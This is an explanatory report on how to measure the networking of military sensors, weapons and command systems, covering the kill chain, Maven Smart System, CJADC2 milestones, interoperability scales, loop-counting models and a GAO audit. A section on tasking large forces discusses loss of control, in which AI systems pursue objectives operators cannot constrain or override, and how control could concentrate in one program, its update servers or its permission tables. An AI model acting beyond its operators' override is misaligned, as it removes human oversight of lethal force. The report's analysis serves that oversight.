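# Measuring how tightly military sensors, weapons and command systems are networked

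## What does it mean to connect sensors, weapons and commanders in one network?

In a networked military force, sensors, weapons and headquarters exchange data through shared links and software, so that a rocket battery can fire at something only a satellite or a distant drone has seen. A sensor detects targets. A shooter can act on them, usually with a weapon, though a radio jammer also counts. A command node is where people or software decide how the shooter should respond, and it may be a tent full of staff officers, an aircraft or a computer program.

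Connecting sensors, weapons and commanders in one network serves command and control, which *Defense Command and Control* (2025) defines as a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces. The report is from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The term also commonly covers the systems that carry information up to the commander and orders back down. The Pentagon's concept for linking those systems across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and with allies, dates from 2019 and is called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes similar efforts in other countries, including Ukraine's Delta system, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with software that helps commanders decide.

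### One target, followed twice

Military doctrine divides an attack into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A sensor picks up something that might be a target (find). Other sensors turn towards it to confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough for a weapon (fix), then keep watching so that the position stays current (track). If they lose it, the staff has to go back a step or two. Officers then choose a weapon, check the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, estimate the damage to whatever stands nearby, and obtain approval (target). This fourth step can take longer than any other. The order then goes to whoever operates the weapon (engage), and sensors look again to see what happened (assess).

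*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives the times for one strike, from first sighting to impact. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. At 2:48 a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. About 48 minutes of that hour passed before the aircraft turned. The strike was fast, but it did not kill Hussein, whom US troops captured that December. Better connections between sensors, commanders and weapons can shorten those 48 minutes, but they don't by themselves improve the quality of the first report.

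In the kind of operations center that GAO found the Pentagon still largely relied on, data about a similar target would come in from several systems on several displays. Drone video might be on one screen, an intercepted radio signal on another, and the positions of friendly aircraft on a third. An analyst reads the coordinates off the first screen, swivels the chair, and types them into another system that holds the combined picture. Officers call this "swivel chair" work. Much of it persists for mundane reasons, such as files in different formats or data at different levels of secrecy.

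*Harnessing Data at the Speed of War*, in the HKS Student Policy Review, illustrates the same problem at sea with an imagined Navy captain. On vacation, the captain can book transport, navigate and check the weather from any device at hand. Aboard the warship, the captain depends on scores of systems that do not exchange data, so the captain and staff have to combine the data themselves. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, has estimated that people spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. The figure is rough and comes from someone who built the replacement, but gathering surely does take most of the time.

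In the connected version, the target passes through the same six steps on one screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the Pentagon's demonstration of its main targeting software, Maven Smart System. An image-recognition model draws a yellow box around a suspected target in live video. The user selects it, and the program shows which aircraft or launchers are near enough to strike and compares them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike, and watches the result through the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

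*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes software that carries a strike request to the chain of command, where officers still have to approve it. Staff no longer have to retype the request, which eliminates many typing errors. But each retyping also gave a person a chance to look at the target and notice a problem. Nobody designed retyping as a safeguard, and it was probably a poor one, but removing it leaves fewer people handling each decision.

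### Four things a connection may allow

"Connected" can mean several things. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (Hoehn, 2022), a background paper for Congress, reports that Pentagon officials compared their goal to Uber. Uber's software tracks where riders and drivers are, finds the best match, and gives the driver directions. In the Pentagon's version, the rider is a target and the driver is the weapon best placed to hit it.

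The Uber analogy illustrates more than the officials used it to show. Uber's system shares information (the positions), recommends an action (the match), and sends something close to an order, though a human driver can decline the trip. The company can also change the app on the driver's phone overnight. A military connection may allow any of these four things without the others.

Sharing information is the most familiar form of connection. The U.S. Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, describes an exercise in which a rocket-launcher unit practiced rapid loading and deployment from a transport aircraft while receiving targeting data through the Maven software. The crew knew more than it otherwise would have, but the department does not describe the software telling it to fire.

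The next step is recommending, in which a program ranks the possible shooters and a person chooses among them. The step after that is tasking, which means sending an order to a unit or a machine. Maven can do this for artillery. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, once a human approves, Maven sends the target and the order to fire to the right unit through the system that the Army and Marine Corps use to control their guns and rockets.

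The fourth thing is changing the software at the other end, which is called an over-the-air update when it is done through a network rather than at a depot. Updates belong in a list about orders because an update can alter how a weapon responds to every later order, while a single order only uses the weapon once. Someone who controlled the updates to ten thousand drones might be able to control the drones without having the right to command them.

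GAO reports that officials of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps counted 62 software updates in ten months of a deployment, and mentions the figure among improvements in finding and checking targets. A headquarters that revises its own programs every few days can write and install code quickly, but it may not be able to update the code inside a launcher or an aircraft.

Air operations show how much these four can differ. While missions are in the air, existing tools already give the staff a common operating picture, one shared map of who and what is where. But the air tasking order, which directs all the sorties for a 24-hour period, takes about 72 hours to prepare. Planners match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft, and each aircraft to a crew, an escort if it needs one, a refueling tanker and a set of radio frequencies. When the best matches conflict, they repeat the process.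 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that in recent practice much of the target list was assembled in Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint slides, and different commands held different versions.

The 72-hour timeline goes back to the Vietnam War. One of the two authors saw it exasperate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when a few dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent might not be struck for three or four days. A faster process, the one that sent the B-1 to Baghdad, handles unexpected targets, but it depends on a few aircraft that commanders hold ready or divert from other missions.

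An air force can have the same picture on every screen and still take three days to put its orders together by hand. The shared picture also doesn't let headquarters change the software aboard the aircraft it shows, which would require a separate channel and separate permissions. Such a force is very advanced in sharing information but has barely begun to automate tasking or update software remotely. It would still score as highly integrated in a survey that counted only who could see the picture.

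### From the radio to the right to give an order

The first layer is physical and consists of radios, satellites and cables. Much of the traffic between aircraft, ships and command nodes runs over tactical data links, which are radio networks that carry machine-readable messages such as a target's position and type. Link 16 is the usual example in American doctrine. The services built their networks separately, and Hoehn notes that the Army's could not interface with the Navy's or the Air Force's. Hoehn also reports that analysts doubt whether any such network can keep working while an enemy jams it.

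A working radio link is no use if the two ends store data differently. The systems also need compatible data formats and application programming interfaces (APIs), which are standard access points that let one program fetch data from another without a person in between. GAO found that many of those the Pentagon uses are proprietary, so the government cannot freely connect new software to systems it already owns. The problem starts with purchasing, because each service wrote its own requirements, each contractor had its own design, and for decades the Pentagon put the performance of individual weapons ahead of their ability to exchange data with others. GAO says full command and control of a contested battlefield would require linking hundreds of critical systems.

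Applications, the programs people look at, sit on top of the formats. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define AI decision-support software by six functions. It ingests data, generates insights for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps that carry out a decision, shares its data, and interfaces with older systems. Ingesting and sharing belong to the first kind of connection, and generating insights belongs to the second. The third begins with automating and interfacing, because an interface that can read a gun battery's status can often send the battery a fire order too. None of the six functions covers changing the software in the weapon itself, so a force could have excellent decision-support software and still lack the fourth kind of connection.

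The last element is permission, which comes in two kinds that are easily confused. The first is permission to see data. Secret data may have to stay on particular networks, and some of it is closed to all foreigners. Access also depends on agreements between governments. The United States may share data with both Australia and Japan, but if those two have no agreement with each other, they cannot join the same data-sharing network. Newer systems rely on "zero trust", a security approach in which the network verifies every person and device that tries to connect, whether from outside or inside.

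The other is permission to order an engagement. Under U.S. Air Force doctrine, the authority to engage a target starts with the joint force commander or, for certain sensitive targets, at a higher level. The commander can delegate it to the head of the air component, who can pass it down to the director of the operations center or one of the director's subordinates. For missions planned in advance, it ends up with the aircrew. For targets that appear during the day, the doctrine advises giving it to whichever command node has the best information and a direct line to the weapon's operator.

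People keep most of these rules in their heads and in binders, but once orders travel through software, somebody also has to write the rules into it as settings for which account may approve what. Hoehn separates two questions that Congress has traditionally asked about command and control: who commands forces, which is a matter of law and rank, and how they do it, which is a matter of technology. Hoehn expected AI to blur the two, since a commander who accepts a recommendation without understanding how the machine produced it has handed part of the command to the machine. A permissions table seems to have a similar effect, because whoever can edit it can change, in practice, whose orders go through.

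### What counts as tasking large forces

Two groups of outsiders want indicators of how tightly these systems are networked. Planners and auditors want to know whether the spending is producing results. The Pentagon asked for over $1.4 billion for CJADC2 in fiscal year 2025 alone, without an agreed way to track progress. The other group worries about loss of control, which *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) defines as AI systems acting with substantial autonomy towards objectives that their operators cannot reliably predict, constrain or override. This group wants to know whether one program could direct large forces, either by itself or on behalf of the few people who controlled it. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is worried about the second possibility, with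 too few "fingers on the button". There is little evidence that military use makes loss of control more likely, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* concedes about smaller conflicts, its own subject. But *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives a good reason to measure anyway, which is that control would be lost through many small, sensible decisions, none of which would raise an alarm on its own.

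An automated layer is software that connects many units and can produce decisions or orders without a person composing each one. It can task large forces if many units receive its orders and carry them out without a person approving each one. There is no agreed threshold for "large", but orders to several brigades or services would qualify, and a dozen drones flown from one console could not reasonably be counted.

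The definition excludes some things that seem to belong. Since the 1980s, the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems have been able to fire at incoming missiles automatically once their operators switch on that mode. This is highly autonomous, but in its basic form it involves a single battery or ship defending against incoming threats, without sending orders to the rest of the force. The air tasking order is a single document that directs a whole day's flying, but staff officers work through the missions, a commander approves them, and aircrews carry them out.

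Those crews at the end of the chain matter because they can refuse an order. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control of nuclear weapons with helping to prevent a world war, and asks whether AI systems in charge of dangerous weapons could allow the same kind of disobedience. If an uncrewed weapon accepts any correctly formatted order, nobody at that end of the chain can refuse it.

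Bulk approval is a difficult case. Suppose a program drafts five hundred fire orders, an officer releases them all with one click, and the units act on them. This counts as tasking large forces because no one approved each order individually. The system for sending Maven's artillery orders already exists, but as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe them, these orders don't meet the definition because a human approves them before they are sent and a crew receives them.

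## How can the tightness of a military network be measured in principle?

Engineers and military researchers have developed three main ways to grade how tightly a military network is connected. Some rate how well two systems exchange data, others rate how a force distributes authority and information, and a smaller group counts the paths that lead from a target through a sensor, a command node and a weapon. The ratings can differ widely for the same force, because it may have excellent data links but leave every decision to one general.

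### Rating the connection between two systems

Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to exchange data and make use of it. The US military's best-known scale for it, the Levels of Information Systems Interoperability (LISI), dates from the 1990s and has five levels:

- Level 0, isolated: the systems have no electronic connection, so people carry data between them by hand.
- Level 1, connected: an electronic link passes simple products of one type, such as text messages or position reports.
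- Level 2, functional: systems on a local network exchange richer products, such as a map with overlays, but each keeps its own data and applications.
- Level 3, domain: systems in one field, such as intelligence, share databases across a wide network, while their applications stay separate.
- Level 4, enterprise: users in different fields share both data and applications, and can work on the same material at once.

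An assessor rates each system on its procedures, applications, infrastructure and data, and the lowest of the four ratings determines its level. Swivel-chair work, in which an operator reads data from one system and retypes it into another, is still common in American operations centers. It counts as level 0 even if both systems are modern.

The Pentagon wanted the scale for planning. The C4ISR Architecture Working Group's *C4ISR Architecture Framework, Version 2.0* is a manual for describing command, communications and intelligence systems in a standard way. One of its diagrams, the Department of Defense's *LISI Reference Model Relationship to Architecture Views*, shows how planners use the scale. They start with an exchange that an operation needs, such as sending a drone's video to an artillery headquarters, and use LISI to determine what level it requires. They then check whether the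 systems at both ends have the capabilities for that level.

LISI's ranking can mislead anyone worried about automated tasking. It puts tactical data links at level 1 because they carry fixed messages of one type, but one of those messages may be an order to fire. Two headquarters that edit the same map together rate far higher, although neither may be able to command anything through it.

Tolk and Muguira (2003), in *The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Models*, argued that existing methods dealt with how engineers implement a connection but neglected whether the two systems model the world in the same way. They proposed the Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model (LCIM), which now has seven levels, numbered from 0 to 6 in *The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* (Wang, Tolk and Wang, 2009). *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems* (2026) turns the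 levels into tests, using the example of a factory that reports its production capacity to a customer. The same tests work for an artillery battery that reports how many shells it has available.

| Level | What the two systems share | A battery reports 40 shells available |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Nothing | Someone has to telephone |
| 1, technical | A communication protocol | The bits arrive |
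| 2, syntactic | A data format | The receiving program reads 40 as a number in the ammunition field |
| 3, semantic | The meaning of terms | It knows that the field counts high-explosive shells |
| 4, pragmatic | The context in which the data apply | It knows that the count is from 6 a.m. and allows for shells fired since |
| 5, dynamic | An understanding of how meaning changes during operation | The battery starts counting pallets, and the program notices and corrects its plans |
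| 6, conceptual | The assumptions behind the data | Both sides agree whether shells reserved for another mission count as available |

Each level requires all the levels below it. An assessor needs the documentation and technical details of both systems, which makes the scale hard for outsiders to apply. According to *Semantic Interoperability in Federated Digital Twin Systems*, something built before the system runs can satisfy levels 1 to 4, while level 5 requires something to happen during operation. So an inspector with the right documents could assess the lower levels without seeing the system run, but would have to watch an exercise to award level 5. Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove that two systems have reached full conceptual interoperability, though it is easier to show that they haven't.

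These scales are popular with researchers, but some doubt that they are practical or mature. *Systems Interoperability Types* (2023), a survey of surveys, found that LCIM came up more often than any other model, and that NATO revised its own scale in 2007 to align with LISI. *Implementation of Formal Standard for Interoperability in M&S/System of Systems Integration* (2024) cites critics who consider LCIM unbalanced in its levels of detail and too large to be practical. Tolk and Muguira called LISI one of the mature models in 2003, but *Measuring Systems Interoperability* (2004) called it "immature" and reported that nobody had a method for tracking interoperability comprehensively.

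The scales are hard to apply to a whole force, partly because they rate pairs of systems, and 200 systems make 19,900 pairs. An average over all of them would be nearly meaningless, since most pairs have no reason to exchange data. No one seems to have shown, either, that a force at level 3 fights better than one at level 1.

An interoperability level also does not measure the dependence that can come with reaching it. LCIM's semantic level, level 3, calls for all participants to exchange information through a single reference model, a kind of shared dictionary. If thirty systems reach level 3 this way, they become more interoperable, but they also all depend on whoever edits the dictionary.

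### Who decides, who talks to whom, and who knows

David Alberts and Richard Hayes, two researchers long associated with the Pentagon's command and control (C2) research program, paid more attention to organization than to equipment. Their work describes a force by three things, which *C2 Approaches* lists as the allocation of decision rights, the patterns of interaction and the distribution of information. Each can vary from narrow to broad, so any way of running a force can be described as a point in a three-dimensional space.

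Cheaper communications made more of that space reachable. AFCEA's *Network-Centric Warfare Offers Warfighting Advantage*, an advocate's article from 2003, says that power in the information age increasingly comes from information sharing, information access and speed. *C2 Approaches* reports that the three dimensions have to change together. If every battalion receives the full picture but must still ask one general for permission to act, the whole force can act only as fast as that general responds.

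NATO set up the research group SAS-065 in 2006 to turn these ideas into a maturity model, which has five levels. In a *conflicted* operation, each participant decides for itself, does not communicate with the others and knows only what its own people report. *De-conflicted* participants agree on boundaries, such as who flies at which altitude, and exchange just enough information to respect them. *Coordinated* participants link their plans in some areas and share the information those areas require. *Collaborative* participants write one shared plan, hand some of their decision rights to the group and stay in broad contact while carrying out the plan. In *edge* command and control, the highest level, participants work out who decides what as events unfold, and they have access to all the relevant information and to each other.

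Rating a force on this scale requires delegation orders, records of who contacted whom, and some evidence of what information reached people in time. An outsider rarely has any of these. Even an insider could be misled, because NATO's description of the levels assumes that participants are willing to share information and do so as often as the mission requires. Allies may agree to collaborate but withhold their best intelligence.

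NATO's researchers later had doubts about their own ladder. An annex to the follow-up group's work calls the original plan of moving all of NATO towards the edge level "arguably a 'one size fits all' idealization." *C2 Agility* (2017), a briefing, treats the three dimensions as variables a commander can control and argues that the best setting depends on the mission and the circumstances. It presents this as a set of testable hypotheses. NATO's *C2 Agility*, the follow-up group's final report, says the group substantially validated its model of agility, the ability to cope with change or exploit it. This is better support than the interoperability scales have. But the group was assessing its own model, and agility is different from a high maturity level, so the result doesn't show that edge forces win.

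The three coordinates are more useful than the maturity level for judging the risk of an automated layer. The maturity scale runs from isolation towards widely shared authority, so it has no level for a force in which one program saw everything, reached every unit and made all the decisions. The coordinates would easily describe such a force as having a very broad distribution of information and a very narrow allocation of decision rights.

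### Counting loops

Neither kind of scale produces a number for the network as a whole. Jeffrey Cares, a consultant who worked with the US Navy, proposed such a number in 2005 in the Information Age Combat Model. *Applying the Information Age Combat Model* (Deller, Bowling and colleagues, 2009) restates the model and applies it. The model divides a force into three kinds of node: sensors, deciders (the command nodes) and influencers (the shooters). Targets are a fourth kind. An arrow from one node to another means that something useful can pass that way, such as a radar echo, a report, an order or a missile.

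A force can affect a target only if four arrows form a closed loop, from the target to a sensor, then to a decider, a weapon and back to the target. The number of loops is therefore the number of ways the force can affect a target, which is more informative than the number of radios.

To count the loops in a large network, analysts write the arrows as a table of ones and zeros called an adjacency matrix. Every node has a row and a column, and a 1 means that an arrow runs from the row's node to the column's node. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the number of two-step paths between any two nodes. The matrix's fourth power gives the number of four-step paths, and the entry where the target's row and column meet is the number of four-step loops from the target back to itself.

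Cares summarized the matrix by its largest eigenvalue, or Perron-Frobenius eigenvalue. This is roughly the factor by which the number of paths grows with each additional step. It is 0 for a network without loops, 1 for a network with a single loop of any length, and above 1 when loops overlap. Researchers had already used this eigenvalue to study feedback in chemical and biological networks.

In the simplest case, the eigenvalue and the loop count contain the same information. Suppose there is one target and the only arrows are those of the basic loop. Every path from the target then returns to it after exactly four steps, and with *N* loops there are *N* possible routes. The number of paths therefore grows by a factor of *N* every four steps, or by the fourth root of *N* per step on average. This average growth factor is the eigenvalue, so its fourth power equals the number of loops.

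### Three ways to wire the same equipment

A simple example is a force with two sensors (a drone and a radar) and two weapons (a rocket launcher and an aircraft). It faces one target, which both sensors can see and both weapons can reach. The only question is how to connect the sensors and weapons.

With separate chains, the drone reports to one headquarters, which commands the launcher, and the radar reports to another, which commands the aircraft, so there are two loops. With a shared decider, both sensors report to a single headquarters that commands both weapons. Either sensor can then lead to either weapon, which makes 2 × 2 = 4 loops. With crossed deciders, both sensors report to each of two headquarters, and each headquarters can command both weapons, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 loops.

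| Arrangement | Loops | Largest eigenvalue | Share of loops through the busiest decider | Loops left if that decider fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chains | 2 | 1.19 | 50% | 1 |
| Shared decider | 4 | 1.41 | 100% | 0 |
| Crossed deciders | 8 | 1.68 | 50% | 4 |

The loop count and the eigenvalue measure integration, the number of useful connections between sensors, command nodes and shooters. The share of loops that pass through the busiest decider measures concentration, how much the network depends on one node. Replacing separate chains with a shared decider raises both integration and concentration. Replacing the shared decider with crossed deciders doubles the number of loops again but halves the concentration. Knowing that a force has become better integrated is therefore not enough to tell whether it depends more or less on one headquarters.

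Eight loops give the force more choice, but not eight times the firepower, because it still has only two weapons. Both headquarters can now give orders to the same aircraft, so somebody has to decide in advance which one the pilot should obey. The model counts the additional arrow as a benefit and doesn't account for the confusion it can cause.

The 50 percent in the bottom row also depends on what counts as a decider. Suppose both headquarters run the same software, which chooses the weapon. All eight loops then pass through one program, even though the buildings and staff are separate. A faulty update or a stolen administrator's account could disable both headquarters at once, leaving no loops. Measured at the level of software, concentration is therefore 100 percent even for the separate chains, which looked like the least connected arrangement.

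An analyst can do the same calculation for a vendor or an AI model by merging all the nodes that share it. Cares, Christian and Manke (2002) give a reason to take such sameness seriously in *Fundamentals of Distributed, Networked Military Forces and the Engineering of Distributed Systems*. They report that research on other kinds of networks suggests systems become much more vulnerable to catastrophic failure as the number of types of element and connection falls, at least in competitive, fast-changing environments. But they don't recommend making every part unique, because getting the parts to work together would then take extraordinary effort.

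A server that distributes updates would not appear in the table, because it isn't part of any of the loops. An analyst looking for a single automated layer would have to add such servers by hand, since whoever controls the updates may effectively control the weapons.

### Does a higher eigenvalue win battles?

In simulations it mostly does. Deller and colleagues built two opposing forces, each with seven sensors, three deciders and seven weapons, plus a node representing all the enemy's targets. Every sensor and weapon belonged to exactly one decider. Such a force can be arranged in 42 meaningfully different ways, and the researchers tested each arrangement against all 42. They ran each of the 1,764 pairings 30 times from random starting positions, for a total of almost 53,000 battles.

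All 42 arrangements have 18 nodes and 28 links, so counting links would not distinguish them. The standard network statistics the researchers checked, such as the average path length between nodes, did not distinguish them either. Only the eigenvalue varied, from 1.821 to 2.280, and it accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the arrangements' average win rates (R² = 0.896).

This is a strong result for such a simple number, but the battles were highly idealized. Deller, Rabadi and colleagues explain in *Modeling the Information Age Combat Model* that the battlefield had no features and that every detection, message and shot succeeded. Deciders could not be destroyed, because losing one would have disabled everything attached to it and the researchers wanted all targets to have equal value.

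That last choice matters a great deal here. The lowest and highest eigenvalues, raised to the fourth power, correspond to 11 and 27 loops. The only way to get 27 is to give one decider five sensors and five weapons, and one of each to each of the other two. The large decider then carries 25 of the 27 loops, or 93 percent. In the arrangements with 11 loops, the busiest decider carries only 5, or 45 percent. The top-rated force was thus extremely concentrated, and the enemy in the experiment could not exploit this. The experiment supports the claim that integration helps, but it can't show how much concentration would hurt a force whose enemy could exploit it.

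Larger simulations weakened the result somewhat. In *The Influence of Network Factors on Network Centric Operations*, Fidanci (2010) tested forces with up to 12 sensors and 12 weapons in just over six million pairings. The two sides' eigenvalues together explained 66.4 percent of the variation in wins, and Fidanci concluded that the eigenvalue needs to be used with other metrics. One reason is that different networks often share the same eigenvalue, and this gets more common as networks grow. Deller, Tolk and colleagues, in *Improving C2 Effectiveness Based on Robust Connectivity*, found that the best predictor combined the eigenvalue with robustness. All of this evidence comes from simulated fights. Nobody appears to have compared a real force's eigenvalue with its performance in a war.

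### From chains to webs

Military planners now talk less about kill chains than about kill webs, in which any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable shooter by more than one route. Webs need links between sensors and between headquarters, which the early simulations left out. *Damage Maximization for Combat Network with Limited Costs* (2022) includes these links by counting longer routes, such as those in which sensors share information before a decision is made. It combines the number of attack routes with the size of the largest connected part of the network, and measures how much an attack would reduce them. *Complex Electromagnetic Space Combat System-of-systems Modeling and Key Node Identification Method* (2025) uses a similar set of sensors, deciders and influencers to identify key nodes in electronic warfare. Both papers treat concentration from the attacker's side, because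 the node on which most loops depend is a good target.

Sideways links break the simple relation between the number of loops and the eigenvalue. If the headquarters of the two separate chains pass targets to each other, either sensor can again lead to either weapon. This gives four loops that run through a sensor and a weapon without visiting any node twice, the same number as with a shared decider, but the eigenvalue is 1.54 instead of 1.41. It is higher because the two headquarters also form a loop with each other, which counts towards the eigenvalue even though it contains no sensor or weapon. Two headquarters that only exchanged messages would have an eigenvalue of 1, the same as a complete kill chain. For a web, it is safer to count the routes from sensor to weapon directly and calculate the concentration from those. In this example, each headquarters lies on three of the four routes,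 or 75 percent.

Even a careful count of routes leaves out time. *Decision Age* (2026) shows that a decision requiring reports from several sensors is only as fresh as the report from the slowest one. In its three-sensor example, the decision was too old for the operation 45 percent of the time, even though the two fast sensors were never out of date. Requiring a report from another fast sensor would add an arrow to the diagram but would not make the decision any fresher.

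The rule for combining reports also changes the number of loops. The table above assumes that one sighting is enough to act on, but targeting doctrine often requires a second sensor to confirm the first. Under that rule, the shared decider has two usable combinations instead of four, one for each weapon, and both fail if either sensor does. With the same wiring, the stricter rule makes the force less prone to mistakes but easier to blind.

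A serious loop count would need a list of all the nodes, the links that work on a given day, the rules for combining reports and the time each step takes. Armed forces keep most of this secret because an enemy could use it to choose targets. The interoperability scales need technical documents that are nearly as hard to obtain. Concentration at the software level may be the easiest quantity to estimate from outside, because contracts and press releases often name the program that a headquarters has adopted, even when the sensors that feed it are undisclosed.

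## What do the Pentagon's milestones for joint command and control measure?

Outsiders rarely get the documents needed to count loops or assign interoperability levels. They mostly see milestones, such as a signed requirement, an announced capability or a division with new equipment. CJADC2 has reached many of these since 2019, and together they are the closest thing to an official public record of its progress.

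### From "every sensor" to 12 functions

The Pentagon first described CJADC2 as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". Outsiders could, at least in principle, have measured progress toward this aim as the share of sensor-shooter pairs that work. But most such pairs would be useless. A mortar crew, for example, has little use for data from a submarine's sonar. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely view the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

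GAO collected later descriptions of CJADC2 from briefings by the CJADC2 Cross-Functional Team, which coordinates the effort across the Pentagon. According to the team, CJADC2 is not an acquisition program with cost and schedule benchmarks, is not "primarily sensor-to-shooter", and has no single defined end state. These descriptions are more sensible than the earlier ones for something the military means to keep improving, but without a defined end state, nobody can say what percentage is finished.

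In 2023 the Pentagon also widened the scope to include allies, adding "Combined" to the front of the original name, Joint All-Domain Command and Control. Margie Palmieri, the deputy chief digital and AI officer, said the department wanted to "send out the signal" that it fights alongside partners, as Demarest (2023) reported in *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*.

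In October 2024 the team finished an initial capabilities document, a formal statement of what the force needs and lacks. It has 12 functions in four areas: awareness, planning, directing forces, and working with allies. The three functions for allies mirror the other three areas, so all 12 can be sorted by what they do:

| | Within US forces | With allies |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Combine and display military and intelligence data; compare the people needed with the people available; track targets continuously | Share data |
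| Planning | Bring the services' actions together for decision-makers; generate courses of action and select the best; align plans with higher headquarters | Include allied weapons and other means in the options |
| Direction | Distribute control and manage authorities, such as rules of engagement; send mission-type orders; monitor whether units achieve their objectives | Inform and direct allied commands and forces |

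Only the bottom row concerns directing forces, and its monitoring function is closer to awareness than to direction. Mission-type orders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave the method to them, so that function fits poorly with a single program that directs every unit. Managing authorities is more worrying, because it could include editing the permissions that determine whose orders go through.

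In GAO's list, none of the functions includes an approval step, so "select optimal courses" could describe an officer choosing from a menu or a program choosing by itself. The list also gives no quantities, so a system could count as performing the tracking function whether it continuously tracked ten targets or ten thousand. The full document has classified parts that may be more specific.

### The audit of April 2025

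GAO examined the Pentagon's whole joint command and control effort between December 2022 and April 2025 and found no framework for guiding investments or tracking progress. Its auditors read plans, briefings and requirements, some of them classified. They also interviewed officials from the services, the Joint Staff and all 11 combatant commands, which run American operations in a region or a specialty such as transport.

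The cross-functional team's documents included a strategy, an implementation plan and campaign plans with dated goals. But Air Force officials and some combatant command officials told GAO that these had not changed how they thought about command and control. Officials at several combatant commands could not explain how their projects contributed. Indo-Pacific Command, whose area includes China, was among those that wanted guidance on which efforts to prioritize. The auditors also read classified documents, so a secret scorecard is unlikely to have existed.

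Meanwhile, the commands had built their own systems. GAO lists data-sharing projects at eight of them, including a network for planning strikes across services in the Pacific and a logistics dashboard at Transportation Command. GAO could not tell how much these projects added to the joint effort, though any of them might be a success by its own standards.

The Pentagon made some progress, even though it had no measure of it. Its digital and AI office had run twelve Global Information Dominance Experiments, held about every three months using live data on operational networks. In one case the office joined two large data systems for military planners. Planners at Central Command, which covers the Middle East, used to get operational plans from one group and supply information from another, then combine them in documents and slides. Now they can see at once whether a plan has supply problems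 and adjust it. Several commands adopted the tool, but GAO found that lessons from such experiments did not spread widely.

Some of the obstacles GAO named are technical or commercial, such as proprietary interfaces and the risk of dependence on one vendor, but engineers can't fix the others. Officials described a database that is critical to cooperation among Australia, Britain and the United States but carries a label barring all foreigners from seeing it. Such labels can be hard to change even when they were too strict to begin with. When money is short, the services may prefer to fund their own capabilities over joint ones. The intelligence agencies have their own data standards and often don't share their data with the wider department.

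The digital and AI office also changed its plans for a common data layer. It began pursuing one in 2023, then under new leadership redefined it as an environment that connects data held in many systems. Its officials told GAO that there would be no single repository or integration layer across the department. This is only mildly reassuring for anyone worried about one automated layer, because a program can draw on many databases without anyone merging them.

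GAO made three recommendations. The Secretary of Defense should:

1. establish a framework that guides investments and tracks progress towards CJADC2's goals;
2. set up a way to share lessons from experiments and real operations;
3. identify, assess and address the main obstacles.

The Pentagon agreed with the second and third recommendations and partly agreed with the first. It replied that the Secretary could judge progress through capability portfolio management, a process for overseeing related programs as a group. The department had not yet fully implemented that process for CJADC2. GAO accepted that the process could largely satisfy the first recommendation if it included clear guidance and a way to track progress.

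In July 2026, fifteen months after the audit, GAO still listed all three recommendations as open. The Pentagon may have done more than that status shows, because GAO keeps a recommendation open until it has confirmed enough action to close it. But there was no public sign of the framework.

### "Real and ready now"

The best-known milestone came on February 21, 2024, fourteen months before the audit, when Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that a "minimum viable capability" for CJADC2 was "real and ready now". In the software industry, a minimum viable product is the smallest version that is useful to somebody. Hicks had asked for the CJADC2 version the previous summer, and the teams had about six months to build it. According to *Hicks Announces Delivery of Initial CJADC2 Capability* (Clark, 2024), it combined applications, data integration and new operational concepts, but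 for security reasons Hicks would not say where it was or what it was for.

Hicks also called it "low latency and extremely reliable". Both can be measured, but the published accounts of the speech give no figure for either, so outsiders could not check the claim.

Officials gave more detail the next day, as reported in DefenseScoop's *What's next for the new CJADC2 minimum viable capability* (2024). Craig Martell, the Pentagon's AI chief, described the capability as the first set of use cases his office had tackled, and "not all of them by a longshot". Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who ran the experiments, said that combatant commands and the Joint Staff were already using it in real operations, though a temporary budget had kept his team from delivering it at the scale they wanted. Operational use is better evidence of a working capability than a demonstration, but it does not show whether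 there were dozens or thousands of users, or whether the software did more than show them information.

Officials said the announcement was also meant as a signal to China, Demarest (2024) reported in *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*. A message meant to deter an adversary has to sound impressive while revealing little, so vagueness was to be expected. Secrecy can also hide progress, since nobody would be obliged to announce that a program had gained the ability to send orders to several brigades.

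Later lists of milestones are no more precise. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), from the US military magazine The Watch, credits CJADC2 with "major milestones" in 2025. The article's examples are two exercises, one with more than 6,000 people from six countries, and two announcements by contractors. One contractor had released a gateway for connecting data links, and the other said its software was ready to deploy. The article does not report how many systems stayed connected after the exercises.

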